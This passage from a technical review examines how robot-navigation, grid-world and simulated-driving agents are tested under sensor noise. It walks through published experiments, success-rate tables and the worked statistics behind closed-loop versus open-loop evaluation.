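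| Noise in the test | Trained on exact readings | Trained with noise of 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 45 cm |
| 100 cm | 100 cm | 82 cm |

Training with noise improves the estimate at the noise level used in training and at twice that level, but worsens it when the readings are exact. A neural network does not have to calculate such an estimate explicitly, but its training rewards actions that have the same effect.

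A comparison of training methods should therefore test each policy both with and without noise. Testing in only one condition can hide a method's benefit or its drawback.

### Location noise in one office

Rosano and colleagues compared agents trained with and without noise in a virtual model of their office, which they ran in the indoor simulator Habitat. The agent received a camera image and the position of its goal relative to its own estimated location. The noise affected that estimate, while the images stayed clean. An episode counted as a success if the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The agents trained with noise had first learned the task without it. These success rates come from 1,000 episodes in each condition:

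| Location noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | – |
| 20 cm and 7° | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| 40 cm and 15° | 56.6% | 79.1% |
| 80 cm and 30° | 18.7% | 41.3% |

At the middle noise level, which the team based on the typical error of an image-based indoor positioning system, training with noise recovered about half of the loss. Agents trained without noise often stopped far from the goal when they failed, while those trained with noise mostly failed close to it, where the task demands the most precision. An error of 40 cm is twice the permitted distance from the goal. If that error applies along each axis, an agent that stopped the first time a reading placed it on the goal would be close enough only about 12% of the time. The successful agents must have combined several readings or used the camera.

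The benefit shrank when the robot's movements were unreliable too. With both kinds of noise at the middle level, training with noise raised the success rate only from 51.0% to 52.9%.

Training with noise made the agents worse when they navigated by real photographs instead of virtual images. Both groups had the same amount of training, and the tests again combined location and movement noise. At the lowest noise level, SPL (success weighted by path length) was 0.66 for agents trained without noise and 0.47 for agents trained with it. The figures were 0.40 and 0.31 at the middle level, and 0.15 and 0.08 at the highest. Rosano and colleagues suspect that navigating by real images was already so difficult that the agents could not also learn to handle the noise.

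Two comparisons needed for a full design are missing. The agents trained with noise were never tested without noise or at any other noise level, so it is unknown how much, if at all, their training worsened their performance in those conditions. All the tests also took place in the office where the agents had trained.

### Lidar noise in part of a maze

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, tested both groups with and without noise. Their simulated robot had 50 steps to find a goal in a maze of 10 × 10 metres. It received 20 lidar distances and the exact distance and direction to the goal. The lidar was noisy only inside a square placed at random at the start of each episode, where errors could reach several metres. The square measured 3, 5 or 7 metres on each side, so the largest covered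 about half the maze.

The team trained policies with no noisy area and with each of the three sizes, then tested them under all four conditions. For PPO, training with the smallest area had a clear cost and a clear benefit:

| Training | Success without noise | Success with the largest noisy area |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| Noisy area of 3 × 3 metres | 68.0% | 54.0% |

Policies trained with noise did better than the clean-trained one once the noisy area in the test reached 5 × 5 metres. With TD3, another standard learning algorithm, training with noise brought no such benefit. The clean-trained policy succeeded in 87.2% of episodes without noise and 51.4% with the largest noisy area. Training with the smallest noisy area reduced the success rate in every test; without noise, it fell to 69.6%. So whether training with noise helps can depend on the learning algorithm, even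 when the robot, the maze and the noise are the same.

The recorded routes of the PPO policies show what the one trained with noise had learned. Each row covers 100 episodes, a smaller sample than the averages above:

| Training | Noisy area in the test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7 × 7 metres | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 × 3 metres | None | 69 | 31 | 0 |
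| 3 × 3 metres | 7 × 7 metres | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The clean-trained policy tended to stop moving when its readings became strange. The policy trained with noise kept going, and had nearly twice as many successes but more than twice as many crashes. On a real robot, the extra crashes could easily outweigh the extra successes.

The reward explains why the policy learned to take this risk. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, a crash cost 1 point, and each step cost 1/50. A robot that stood still for 50 steps therefore lost 1 point, as much as in a crash. If an attempt takes t steps and succeeds with probability p, its expected reward, ignoring the small discount on later rewards, is about

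$$p - (1-p) - \frac{t}{50} = 2p - 1 - \frac{t}{50}$$

This is better than −1 whenever p is greater than t/100, so a 25-step attempt was worth making if it had more than a 25% chance of success. With a heavier penalty for crashes, the same noise in training might have produced a more careful policy.

### The same noise in a different place

Wisniewski and colleagues also trained policies with a camera, which went completely black inside the affected area. In these experiments, the goal was always in the centre of the maze. The second test map for these policies had no obstacles, and the blackout always surrounded the goal.

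A blackout area of 3 × 3 metres on the training map reduced the success rate of a clean-trained policy from 90.8% to 73.2%. The policy was trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings. On the map without obstacles, a blackout reduced its success rate from almost 100% to almost zero. Three other algorithms showed the same drop.

The apparent large interaction between noise and an unfamiliar map is confounded by where the blackout was placed. The blackout covered a random place on the training map but always surrounded the goal on the unfamiliar map, so the robot could not avoid it there. To measure an interaction, the tester has to apply the noise in the same way on both kinds of map.

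After training with blackouts of 3 × 3 metres, the DreamerV3 policy reached the goal in 87 of 100 episodes on the map without obstacles, and a PPO policy in 71. The recorded routes show the PPO robot driving in circles inside the blackout until it hit the goal, which usually worked because there were no obstacles to run into. After training with blackouts of 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 metres, PPO could not find the goal on this map even with a working camera.

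### A larger dose or a new type of noise

The lidar policies were trained and tested on the same type of noise, and only the size of the affected area changed. Such a test shows whether a policy can cope with more of a fault it was trained on, but not how it would react to a fault absent from training, such as missing readings or a scanner mounted at a slight angle.

Noise counts as a new type if it follows a different rule from the training noise, even when individual readings look the same. A constant offset is therefore a new type for a policy trained with independent errors, as it was for the robot hand of Pei and colleagues.

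Training against one disturbance can make a policy more vulnerable to another. Wisniewski and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding that policies trained to resist deliberate attacks were more sensitive to blur and changes in brightness than ordinary policies.

For ROBUSTNAV, Chattopadhyay and colleagues followed the strictest rule and kept all their test corruptions out of training. Other claims need less strict rules:

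| Claim about the policy | Noise it may meet in training | What must be new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| It copes with unforeseen faults | None of the tested types | Type of noise, maps |
| It copes with a worse version of a known fault | The same type at lower levels | Level of noise, maps |
| Training has prepared it for this fault | The same type and level | Random draws, maps |

The random draws must be new even in the last case. If the same speckles appear in every training image, a network can learn to subtract them, which will not help with a camera that produces different speckles.

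A developer who knows that the robot's lidar will sometimes lose readings should include missing readings in training. The developer can then save another fault, such as an offset, for the test to find out whether the policy has become more robust in general or only to missing readings.

### The indoor-training effect

Training under the test conditions does not always give the best test result. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared two agents in noisy versions of simple video games, one trained in the noisy game and the other in the normal game. In many cases, the agent trained in the normal game scored higher in the noisy one. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basic strokes better indoors, without wind, and then play better outdoors.

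The experiments used 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. The noisy versions added random numbers to the probabilities of moving from one game state to another, so the game occasionally jumped to a state the normal rules did not allow. Most of the agents stored a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. Each result is an average over 500 agents trained for 1,000 episodes.

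The advantage of clean training depended on what the agents had explored. When both agents had tried nearly the same combinations of state and action, the one trained in the normal game usually did as well or better. The agent trained with noise tended to do better when the noise had led it to situations that never came up in the normal game.

This noise affected the transitions rather than the sensors, so the agents always saw the true state of the game, but their moves sometimes had unexpected results. Unreliable transitions can leave the best action unchanged in most states, and an agent may then learn that action more easily in a game without noise. Sensor noise more often changes the best action. For example, a driver with a blurred view should slow down, but an agent trained only with clear sensors has no reason to learn this.

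Even so, clean training sometimes works better under sensor noise too. The TD3 policies with lidar did best in every noisy test when they had been trained without noise. So did the office agents that used real photographs, although the noise in the office tests also affected movement. Anyone who trains a policy with noise should therefore run a clean-trained version through the same noisy tests to check whether the training noise helped.

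## What have grid-world tests found?

In a small grid world, a program can calculate the best score any policy could reach with a given sensor. Testers can then separate the loss that noise makes unavoidable from the loss a better policy would have prevented. Most losses in the published tests below look preventable.

### The performance ceiling

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor that ends in a fork. A sign at the start shows whether the goal is on the left or the right, and the agent's sensor misreads the sign 20% of the time. An agent that reads the sign once cannot succeed in more than 80% of episodes. If it can stay and read the sign again, with a new independent error each time, it can follow the majority. Three readings give the right majority with a probability of

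$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

and five readings raise this to 94.2%. These limits are performance ceilings. A success rate of 80% is perfect for an agent that gets one reading, but 14 points too low for an agent that has time for five. If the same misreading lasts for the whole episode, the ceiling stays at 80% however often the agent looks, just as averaging cannot remove a constant offset.

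An agent can also decide during an episode when to stop taking sensor readings. If it stops once one direction leads by two readings, it chooses correctly in 94.1% of episodes and needs only 2.9 readings on average.

The general method is belief tracking. The agent keeps a probability b(s) for every possible state s and updates these probabilities after each action a and observation o:

$$b'(s') \propto p(o\mid s') \sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

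The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely. In the corridor, each "left" reading multiplies the odds of left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three in a row raise its probability from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98%.

Belief tracking gives the same answer as a majority vote when the error rates are equal, but it can give a different answer when they are unequal. Suppose the sensor misreads a left sign 40% of the time and a right sign only 5% of the time. After one "left" and two "right" readings, the probability that the sign is left is 68%, because a false "left" reading is rare.

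To find the best achievable performance on a whole task with a step limit, a program works backwards from the last step and calculates the best action for every belief the agent could hold. The number of beliefs grows quickly with the number of steps, so this method is practical only for small problems. Without a step limit, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, built an agent that tracks beliefs in a 9 × 9 grid with five rooms. Its position reading had a 10% chance of showing a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, and the agent knew this error rate. When they made the readings in one room much noisier, the agent took a longer route around that room. When they removed the extra noise, it went back to the shorter route.

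A test that measured only path length would score this detour as worse performance. The detour may or may not be the best response, because the agent's planning rule penalizes uncertain observations in themselves, so the agent could avoid a noisy room that it could have crossed safely.

### CookieWorld and SymbolWorld

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that use a *reward machine*, a small diagram of the task whose states record the agent's progress. One state might stand for "button not pressed yet" and another for "looking for the cookie". A labelling function turns what happens in the grid into events, such as "in the green room" or "button pressed", which move the machine between states. The agent learns separate action values for each state of the machine, so the machine serves as its memory.

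The two grid worlds have the same layout of three rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent earns 1 point for eating it. In SymbolWorld, the orange room shows a club, spade or diamond, sometimes with an arrow. The agent must go to the matching symbol in the room the arrow indicates, or in either room if there is no arrow. The right symbol earns 1 point, and a wrong one deducts 1 point and ends the episode.

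Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents in each world without noise, using hand-written reward machines, until they always succeeded. In the test, the noise level was the probability that the program would alter the set of events reported at a given step. It picked one event from the set and replaced it with one drawn at random from all possible events, or deleted it if the draw returned the same event. Everything else the agent observed stayed exact. Each agent ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps at each noise level:

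| Noise level | CookieWorld: success | CookieWorld: steps to success | SymbolWorld: success | SymbolWorld: steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35.8 | 100% | 18.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 36.0 | 99.9% | 18.6 |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 99.3% | 19.1 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41.4 | 96.6% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 92.9% | 22.4 |

Noise barely lowered the success rate in SymbolWorld. Every failed episode there ended with the agent reaching the wrong symbol, whereas every failed episode in CookieWorld ran out of time. At 30% noise, SymbolWorld agents took about 20.6 steps to reach a wrong symbol, nearly the same as in a successful episode, so an observer would have seen the agent walk efficiently to its destination in either case.

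A single wrong label can cause such a failure. Suppose the orange room shows a club and a left arrow. When the agent first receives these events, the machine moves to the state for "fetch the club on the left". If noise changes the label from club to spade at that moment, the machine moves to the state for the spade instead. No later reading of the sign can move it back, so the agent pursues the wrong goal even if the noise stops.

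Such failures were rare because the noise had to occur at one particular moment and produce another valid instruction. Most random replacements are not valid instructions, so the machine waits and gets another reading at the next step. A real image recognizer could cause many more failures. If it mistook the symbol for one of the other two in 30% of first readings, an agent that commits immediately would choose the wrong symbol in about 30% of episodes instead of 3%.

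The best achievable score is close to 100% in both worlds. In SymbolWorld, the sign stays visible while the agent is in the orange room, so the agent could wait until it had read one instruction clearly more often than the others. In CookieWorld, it could press the button once and search both rooms in turn without using the labels. The agents therefore fall short mostly because they treat every label as correct, which had always worked in training.

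### Reward machines with unreliable sensors

An agent can instead keep a probability for each state of the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Prob-IRM. The system also learns the machine from noisy records of past episodes, so nobody has to write it by hand. The policy is a neural network that receives the agent's position and the current probabilities.

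The calculation starts with how far to trust a sensor. In one example, an office of 108 cells has two coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in cells with and without coffee. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is some is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} = 0.65$$

because the 106 other cells offer so many chances for a false alarm. The agent should therefore be only 65% sure that it has collected coffee.

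Parac and colleagues describe their noise levels by the probability that a reported event is real. At their highest noise level, a report is correct 80% of the time. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor would need to be right in about 99.5% of cells to achieve that. Their "20% error rate" is therefore a far smaller disturbance than misreading one cell in five.

The tests used five sets of ten random office maps and three tasks: bringing coffee to the office, bringing coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. The main tests added noise only to the sensor for the first required event or, in the coffee-and-mail task, to both the coffee and mail sensors. The agents trained under the same noise, so the results don't show how they would handle a new fault.

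Prob-IRM learned both delivery tasks at every noise level and matched an agent given a correct hand-written reward machine, though it took longer to train. It also learned to visit the four places when reports were 90% reliable, but at 80% one of the five runs went badly. An older method that learns reward machines without allowing for noise did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent network without a reward machine never solved the office tasks reliably, even with perfect sensors, so its failures under noise are weak evidence about the effect of noise.

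When reports were 80% reliable, agents learned sequences of up to three places, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to error-free records becoming exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. The chance that every report is correct is 51% for a sequence of three and 33% for a sequence of five.

In another test, all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, and the learned machine did better than the hand-written one, even though the hand-written one describes the task perfectly. At every step, there was a small probability that the sensors had missed both the coffee and the delivery. In the hand-written machine, these probabilities added up until the agent treated the task as finished, which ended the episode early. They added up more slowly in the learned machine.

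The simpler alternative to tracking probabilities is to treat an event as real if its probability meets a threshold. When reports were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 excluded every event, so the agent learned nothing.

Belief tracking can also go wrong if it treats repeated readings as new evidence. In an example by Parac and colleagues, an agent walks into a wall and stays in a cell where the sensor has reported coffee. Their update rule treats each further step there as a new chance of having found coffee, so after n steps the probability is about

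$$1 - (1 - 0.65)^n$$

It rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. This had little effect in the experiments, but it could matter for an agent that often waits or revisits places.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested a similar problem in a gold-mining grid. The agent must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but arriving without gold ends the episode. It never directly observes whether it has found gold, and digging twice in the same cell should not make it more confident that it has. Thresholds and independent belief updates both worked nearly perfectly without label errors, but each was sensitive to errors in at least one of the two noise patterns tested.

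### Acting, holding back or looking again

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compared three hand-written policies for agents that know their sensor is unreliable, using a simulation of foraging animals. The simulation uses a continuous square of 100 × 100 units, but the perceptual error is a wrong label, as in a grid world.

Each run had 50 agents, 150 pieces of food and 20 predators that stayed in place. An agent received a label for the nearest object, "food" or "predator", and a second noisy signal, and combined them into a probability that the object was food. Touching a predator was fatal, and an agent without food eventually starved. The policies differed in how they used the probability:

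- The blind policy approaches whatever is more likely to be food and avoids everything else.
- The skeptical policy approaches or avoids an object only if it is at least 65% sure, and otherwise takes a random step.
- The verifying policy stops when it is less than 65% sure and spends energy on a more accurate reading.

Szczecina ran each policy 20 times at every noise level, for up to 750 steps. With up to 10% of labels wrong, agents survived for about 700 steps under all three policies. The blind policy reached about 650 steps with 20% of labels wrong, but only 200 with 50% wrong. The other two declined more slowly, and the verifying policy did best at every noise level.

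A second series of tests mislabeled predators as food more often than food as predators. At the highest setting, the label for a predator was "food" 75% of the time, and the skeptical policy did about as badly as the blind one. The verifying policy still kept deaths by predators low, though more of its agents starved as the noise increased.

The 65% limit is probably too low for a fatal mistake. If food is worth G and meeting a predator costs L, approaching an object that is food with probability p pays off on average when

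$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

A limit of 50% is right only if missing a meal is as bad as dying. A limit of 65% implies that dying is about twice as bad, and if it is ten times as bad, the limit should be 91%. An agent with a stricter skeptical policy might have survived longer or starved sooner, but the study used only one limit.

The verifying policy also had an advantage over the agent at the corridor sign, because its second reading came from a better sensor. The results show that a more accurate reading is worth taking here, but not that a second, equally noisy reading would be. The description of the blind policy is also inconsistent. In one place the policy follows the combined probability, and in another it follows only the label, which would make it a weaker baseline.

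Blind agents approached predators more often as noise increased, but the rate dropped at the highest noise levels because agents that died early had less time to make mistakes.

### One controller for many grids

A policy that works in one grid may fail in another that gives it the same observations. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) look for a single controller that works in a set of possible worlds when the agent doesn't know which one it is in. They score the controller by its result in the world where it performs worst.

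The smallest example in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) is a grid that an agent must cross while wind sometimes pushes it south. An obstacle is in one of three rows, which gives three possible worlds. The agent can't observe its position, only whether its current row contains the obstacle and whether it has reached the exit. A controller built for one world hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the others. The robust controller keeps the probability of a collision to about 2% in all three, and it needs only two memory states to solve the problem almost optimally.

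The training method alternates between two steps. First, a verification program called PAYNT calculates which world is worst for the current controller. The method then adjusts the controller to do better in that world. PAYNT doesn't have to go through every world separately, because it analyzes the parts shared by several worlds just once. The scores are exact expected values, so they have no sampling error from running a limited number of episodes.

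A larger test used an 8 × 8 grid with five obstacles, which gives about 12,000 possible worlds. Galesloot and colleagues trained several controllers on ten of these worlds and one on the full set. These scores come from one run, and those closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Average of the ten worlds | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one world | −132 | −232 | −431 |
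| Trained for the best average over ten | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| Trained for the worst case over ten | −133 | −149 | −220 |
| Trained for the worst case over all | – | – | −206 |

The controllers in the first and third rows have almost the same average score, but the first scores about twice as badly in its worst world. The controller trained for the worst case over ten worlds did worse in eight of them than the one trained for the best average.

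Controllers trained for the worst case over only ten worlds did little better in the remaining worlds than those trained for the best average. Over ten repetitions with different sets of worlds, they reached 84% of the score of a controller trained on all worlds, compared with 81% for those trained for the best average, each with a standard error of four percentage points. In a 5 × 5 grid with patrolling opponents, results varied too much between repetitions to show which training method was better.

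In the two grid tasks, only the obstacles or the opponents differed between worlds, so neither task tested sensor noise, although Robohub mentions sensor errors that differ between worlds. The method could treat each possible error rate of a sensor as a separate world. It would then produce a controller with a guaranteed minimum score for all the listed error rates, and a tester could compare that minimum with the ceiling for each rate.

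### From wrong labels to noisy measurements

Noise levels for cell labels can't be converted into noise levels for continuous sensors. A wrong label has no size, so a label test can vary only how often errors occur, while a range finder test can also vary how large they are. A policy that tolerates 30% wrong labels may not tolerate a 30 cm range error. Small distance errors can cause small steering errors, whereas a wrong label can immediately switch the agent to a different goal.

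Parac and colleagues also tested their system in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that moves continuously and must touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. The system learned all three tasks at every noise level. But it received exact positions and speeds, and only the detection of the first colour was unreliable, so despite the continuous movement, this was still a test of wrong labels.

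In *DEIR*, Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023) scaled MiniGrid observations to between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 during training. Their agents earned a bonus for finding new situations, and noise makes every observation look new. In three-quarters of the noisy tasks, the older bonus methods lost nearly all their return, while Wan and colleagues' own method lost at most a quarter in any of them. The noise disrupted exploration during training, so the result does not predict how well a trained policy would handle noise.

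The benefit of looking again may not transfer to cars either. An agent in a grid world can usually wait a step with little risk, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. A recognizer that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle will probably repeat the mistake in the next frame, so another look helps less than in a grid world where errors are independent at each step.

Calculating the best possible performance under sensor noise requires the exact probability of every observation in every state. The tester chooses these probabilities in a grid world, but nobody knows them for a camera on a real street. A tester can still compare a driving policy with the best one trained under the same noise, but the trained policy's performance is only a lower limit on what is possible.

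## What have simulated-car tests found?

Simulated cars often stay on the road when noise makes their steering rougher, but start to crash after a modest further increase in noise. Cars with several sensors handle noise better if they were trained with some sensors missing, or if the policy can estimate which readings are faulty. Noise levels can rarely be compared across studies because each study defines and scores them differently.

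### Why driving needs closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds the policy a recorded drive and compares the policy's steering with the original driver's. The recording follows the original route regardless of how the policy steers. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, so a small steering error changes the next view.

Errors can then accumulate. Suppose a policy makes an unrecoverable mistake in one step out of 1,000. It is right 99.9% of the time in an open-loop test, but a closed-loop drive of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one such mistake.

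A policy can also correct its errors. Suppose a car is e metres from the centre of its lane. At each step it reads this distance with an independent error ε, then steers back by a fraction k of the reading:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k(e_t + \varepsilon_t)$$

If ε has standard deviation σ, the variance v of the car's position settles where v = (1 − k)²v + k²σ². The typical distance from the centre is therefore

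$$\sqrt{v} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}}$$

With k = 0.2 and σ = 50 cm, this is 17 cm. A second policy that makes steering errors of the same size but never steers back would drift by 10 cm × √t after t steps, or 2 metres after 400 steps. If the human driver in a recording keeps to the centre, both policies would get the same open-loop score, because the car is never anywhere else in the recording.

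Only closed-loop tests can measure a crash rate, but open-loop tests are still useful for comparing policies on identical images. A tester can corrupt a recording and measure how far each policy's planned route moves, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat.

### Racing in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic car handling. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive laps as fast as possible. Its 32 inputs include the car's velocity and acceleration, 13 distances to the edge of the track, and the track's curvature at ten points ahead. On the track used for the noise test, the network completed a lap in 75.91 seconds, 0.15 seconds faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players.

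The team then added uniform noise to the readings in a closed-loop test, without retraining the agent. With up to 2% noise, the agent still beat the fastest human. Above that level, its controls began to jitter and it lost speed, but it did not touch the edge of the track with noise up to 9%. Lap time therefore revealed the effect of noise at much lower levels than crashes would have. The test covered one trained agent on one track.

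Fuchs and colleagues also delayed the agent's responses, which has the same effect as delaying its readings. A delay of 20 milliseconds made little difference, and one of 50 milliseconds added 0.3 seconds per lap. At 100 milliseconds, the agent braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. At 150 milliseconds, it often hit the edge of the track and lost more than six seconds.

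The lane example shows why a delay can suddenly become dangerous. A car with delayed readings corrects an error it may already have removed, so it swings from side to side. With k = 0.2, the swings die out if the readings are seven steps late, but grow if they are eight steps late.

Four years later, Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained agents to race using camera images, in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024). Each agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the track and 17 numbers about the car's own motion and controls. On the Monza track, 94% of the agents' laps were faster than the best of about 138,000 human players.

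The team separately tested noise in the 17 numbers and in the image. Every agent completed laps with 2% noise in the numbers, a third did so with 4%, and none could drive with more than 6%. Average lap times also rose, but they include only completed laps, so they leave out the agents that noise affected most.

These limits look lower than the 9% of the earlier agent, but the two tests differ in several ways:

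| | 2020 test | 2024 test of motion readings |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | All 32 numbers | 17 numbers, with a clean image |
| Steering output | Steering angle | Change in steering angle |
| Decisions per second | 60 | 10 |
| Condition for passing | No contact with the edge of the track | Completed lap |
| Agents | One | Several |

The number of decisions per second could matter a great deal. If the noise is independent at each step, an agent that gets six times as many readings per second can reduce its average error by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Steering errors also persist until a later action corrects them if the agent chooses changes in the steering angle rather than setting the angle anew at each step.

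Neither team converts its percentages into physical units. If 9% means 9% of the 100-metre range of the earlier agent's distance sensors, an error could reach 9 metres, which is most of the width of many race tracks. If it means 9% of the reading, the error for a track edge 5 metres away would be at most 45 cm.

To test noise in the image, Vasco and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen pixels at every step. The agents consistently completed laps with up to 10% of the pixels missing, but none did with 20% missing. An agent trained without images could not drive at all, so these results do not mean that the agents depended less on the camera than on the motion readings.

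The 10% is the share of pixels that are missing, not the size of an error. The other 90% stay exact, and neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. The chance that all nine pixels in a given 3 × 3 block are missing is one in a billion. The 17 motion readings are much less redundant.

The agents could tolerate hundreds of dead pixels, but which pixels were missing mattered as much as how many. When the team blacked out the pixels that most influenced steering, about 5% of the image at most, the agents covered much less of the track. They also failed to complete laps when the time of day, and therefore the light, differed from training, even though the camera worked perfectly.

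### Lane keeping with small networks

*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether controllers can keep a car on an ordinary road in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, VISTA calculates the camera's view from the new position.

The networks learned open-loop, by predicting the curvature of a human driver's path from recorded images. Training included views in which the car pointed the wrong way, so the networks could learn to recover. It also varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, but did not include Gaussian noise.

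All five networks have the same type of image-processing layers, followed by a small recurrent network. The team compared two kinds of neuron. In a CT-RNN (continuous-time recurrent neural network), a neuron's activity fades at a fixed rate, while in an LTC (liquid time-constant network) the rate depends on the input. The team also compared a sparse arrangement of four layers with a dense one that connects every neuron to every other.

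In the closed-loop tests, a crash meant that the car left the road. These are the crash rates in per cent, with 125 runs in each condition:

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Summer, variance 0.1 | Winter, variance 0.1 | Summer, variance 0.2 | Winter, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| LTC, dense | 19 | 6,365 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 19 | 482 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
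| CT-RNN, sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CT-RNN, dense | 64 | 8,320 | 9 | 6 | 68 | 25 |

Without noise, only the dense CT-RNN crashed, in 2% of the winter runs.

Doubling the noise variance from one level to the next raises the standard deviation by only 41%, from 0.32 to 0.45. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the brightness changes in training suggest, both levels are very large errors for a single pixel. The networks can tolerate this noise because their image layers combine many pixels, whose independent errors partly cancel.

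Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. For the two LTC networks in summer, the difference in crash rates divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.18-0.11}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.11\times0.89}{125}+\dfrac{0.18\times0.82}{125}}} = \frac{0.07}{0.044} \approx 1.6$$

If the sparse and dense LTCs had the same true crash rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time, so the experiment does not reliably show that the sparse LTC is safer. The advantage of sparse wiring is clear for CT-RNNs, since the dense network crashed in 68% of summer runs and the sparse ones in 5% and 20%.

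Farsang and colleagues also conclude that LTC neurons make driving more robust, but the crash rates only partly support this. Among the sparse networks with 19 neurons, the LTC crashed less often than the CT-RNN in both seasons, but it had almost four times as many parameters. When the team matched the number of parameters instead, the CT-RNN had the lower crash rate in summer, 5% versus 11% for the LTC. That gap is 1.8 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

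These calculations treat the runs as independent. The true uncertainty could be larger if the crash tests used several of the five copies of each network that the team trained.

As noise increased, steering became less smooth before crashes began. For the sparse LTC in summer, the highest rate of change in the network's output rose by 42% at a noise variance of 0.1, although none of the 125 runs crashed. But smooth steering does not guarantee safety. Under the same noise, the two dense networks steered about equally smoothly, while the CT-RNN left the road in 9% of runs and the LTC in none.

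Open-loop error on clean recordings predicted how the networks ranked by crashes fairly well. The sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons had the lowest error and the fewest summer crashes under the stronger noise, while the dense CT-RNN had the highest error and the most crashes. But open-loop error could not have shown that four of the networks would go from no crashes at one noise level to crashes in up to a fifth of runs at the next.

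The stronger noise caused fewer crashes in winter than in summer for every network. The networks relied mainly on the road surface in summer and on the road's edges in winter. This may explain the difference, because edges may be easier to detect through noise when there is snow beside the road.

### Attention maps under noise

Researchers find out which parts of an image a network uses by calculating an attention map, which highlights the pixels with the most influence on its internal signals. To see whether noise changes the map, they can compare a clean map x with a noisy map y by their structural similarity:

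$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a map, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, used this measure to compare nine kinds of recurrent neuron, each in a dense network of 19 neurons. They trained every network three times and compared 1,600 pairs of maps in each season, at the same noise variances of 0.1 and 0.2. The most stable maps came from LRC networks, an extension of LTCs in which the input controls the speed of each neuron in two ways.

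Accuracy without noise does not explain this advantage. One LRC network had an open-loop error of 0.142 and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had 0.145, but the LSTM's maps changed considerably more under noise.

A car can leave the road even when its maps are stable, because the maps describe the image-processing layers, and the recurrent neurons that follow can still turn slightly altered signals into bad steering. In the 2024 experiment, the sparse LTC had the most stable maps, yet the sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons crashed less often in summer under the stronger noise. Farsang and Grosu measured how much the maps changed but not how often cars crashed under noise, so whether LRC networks drive more safely is still unknown.

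### Training with missing sensors

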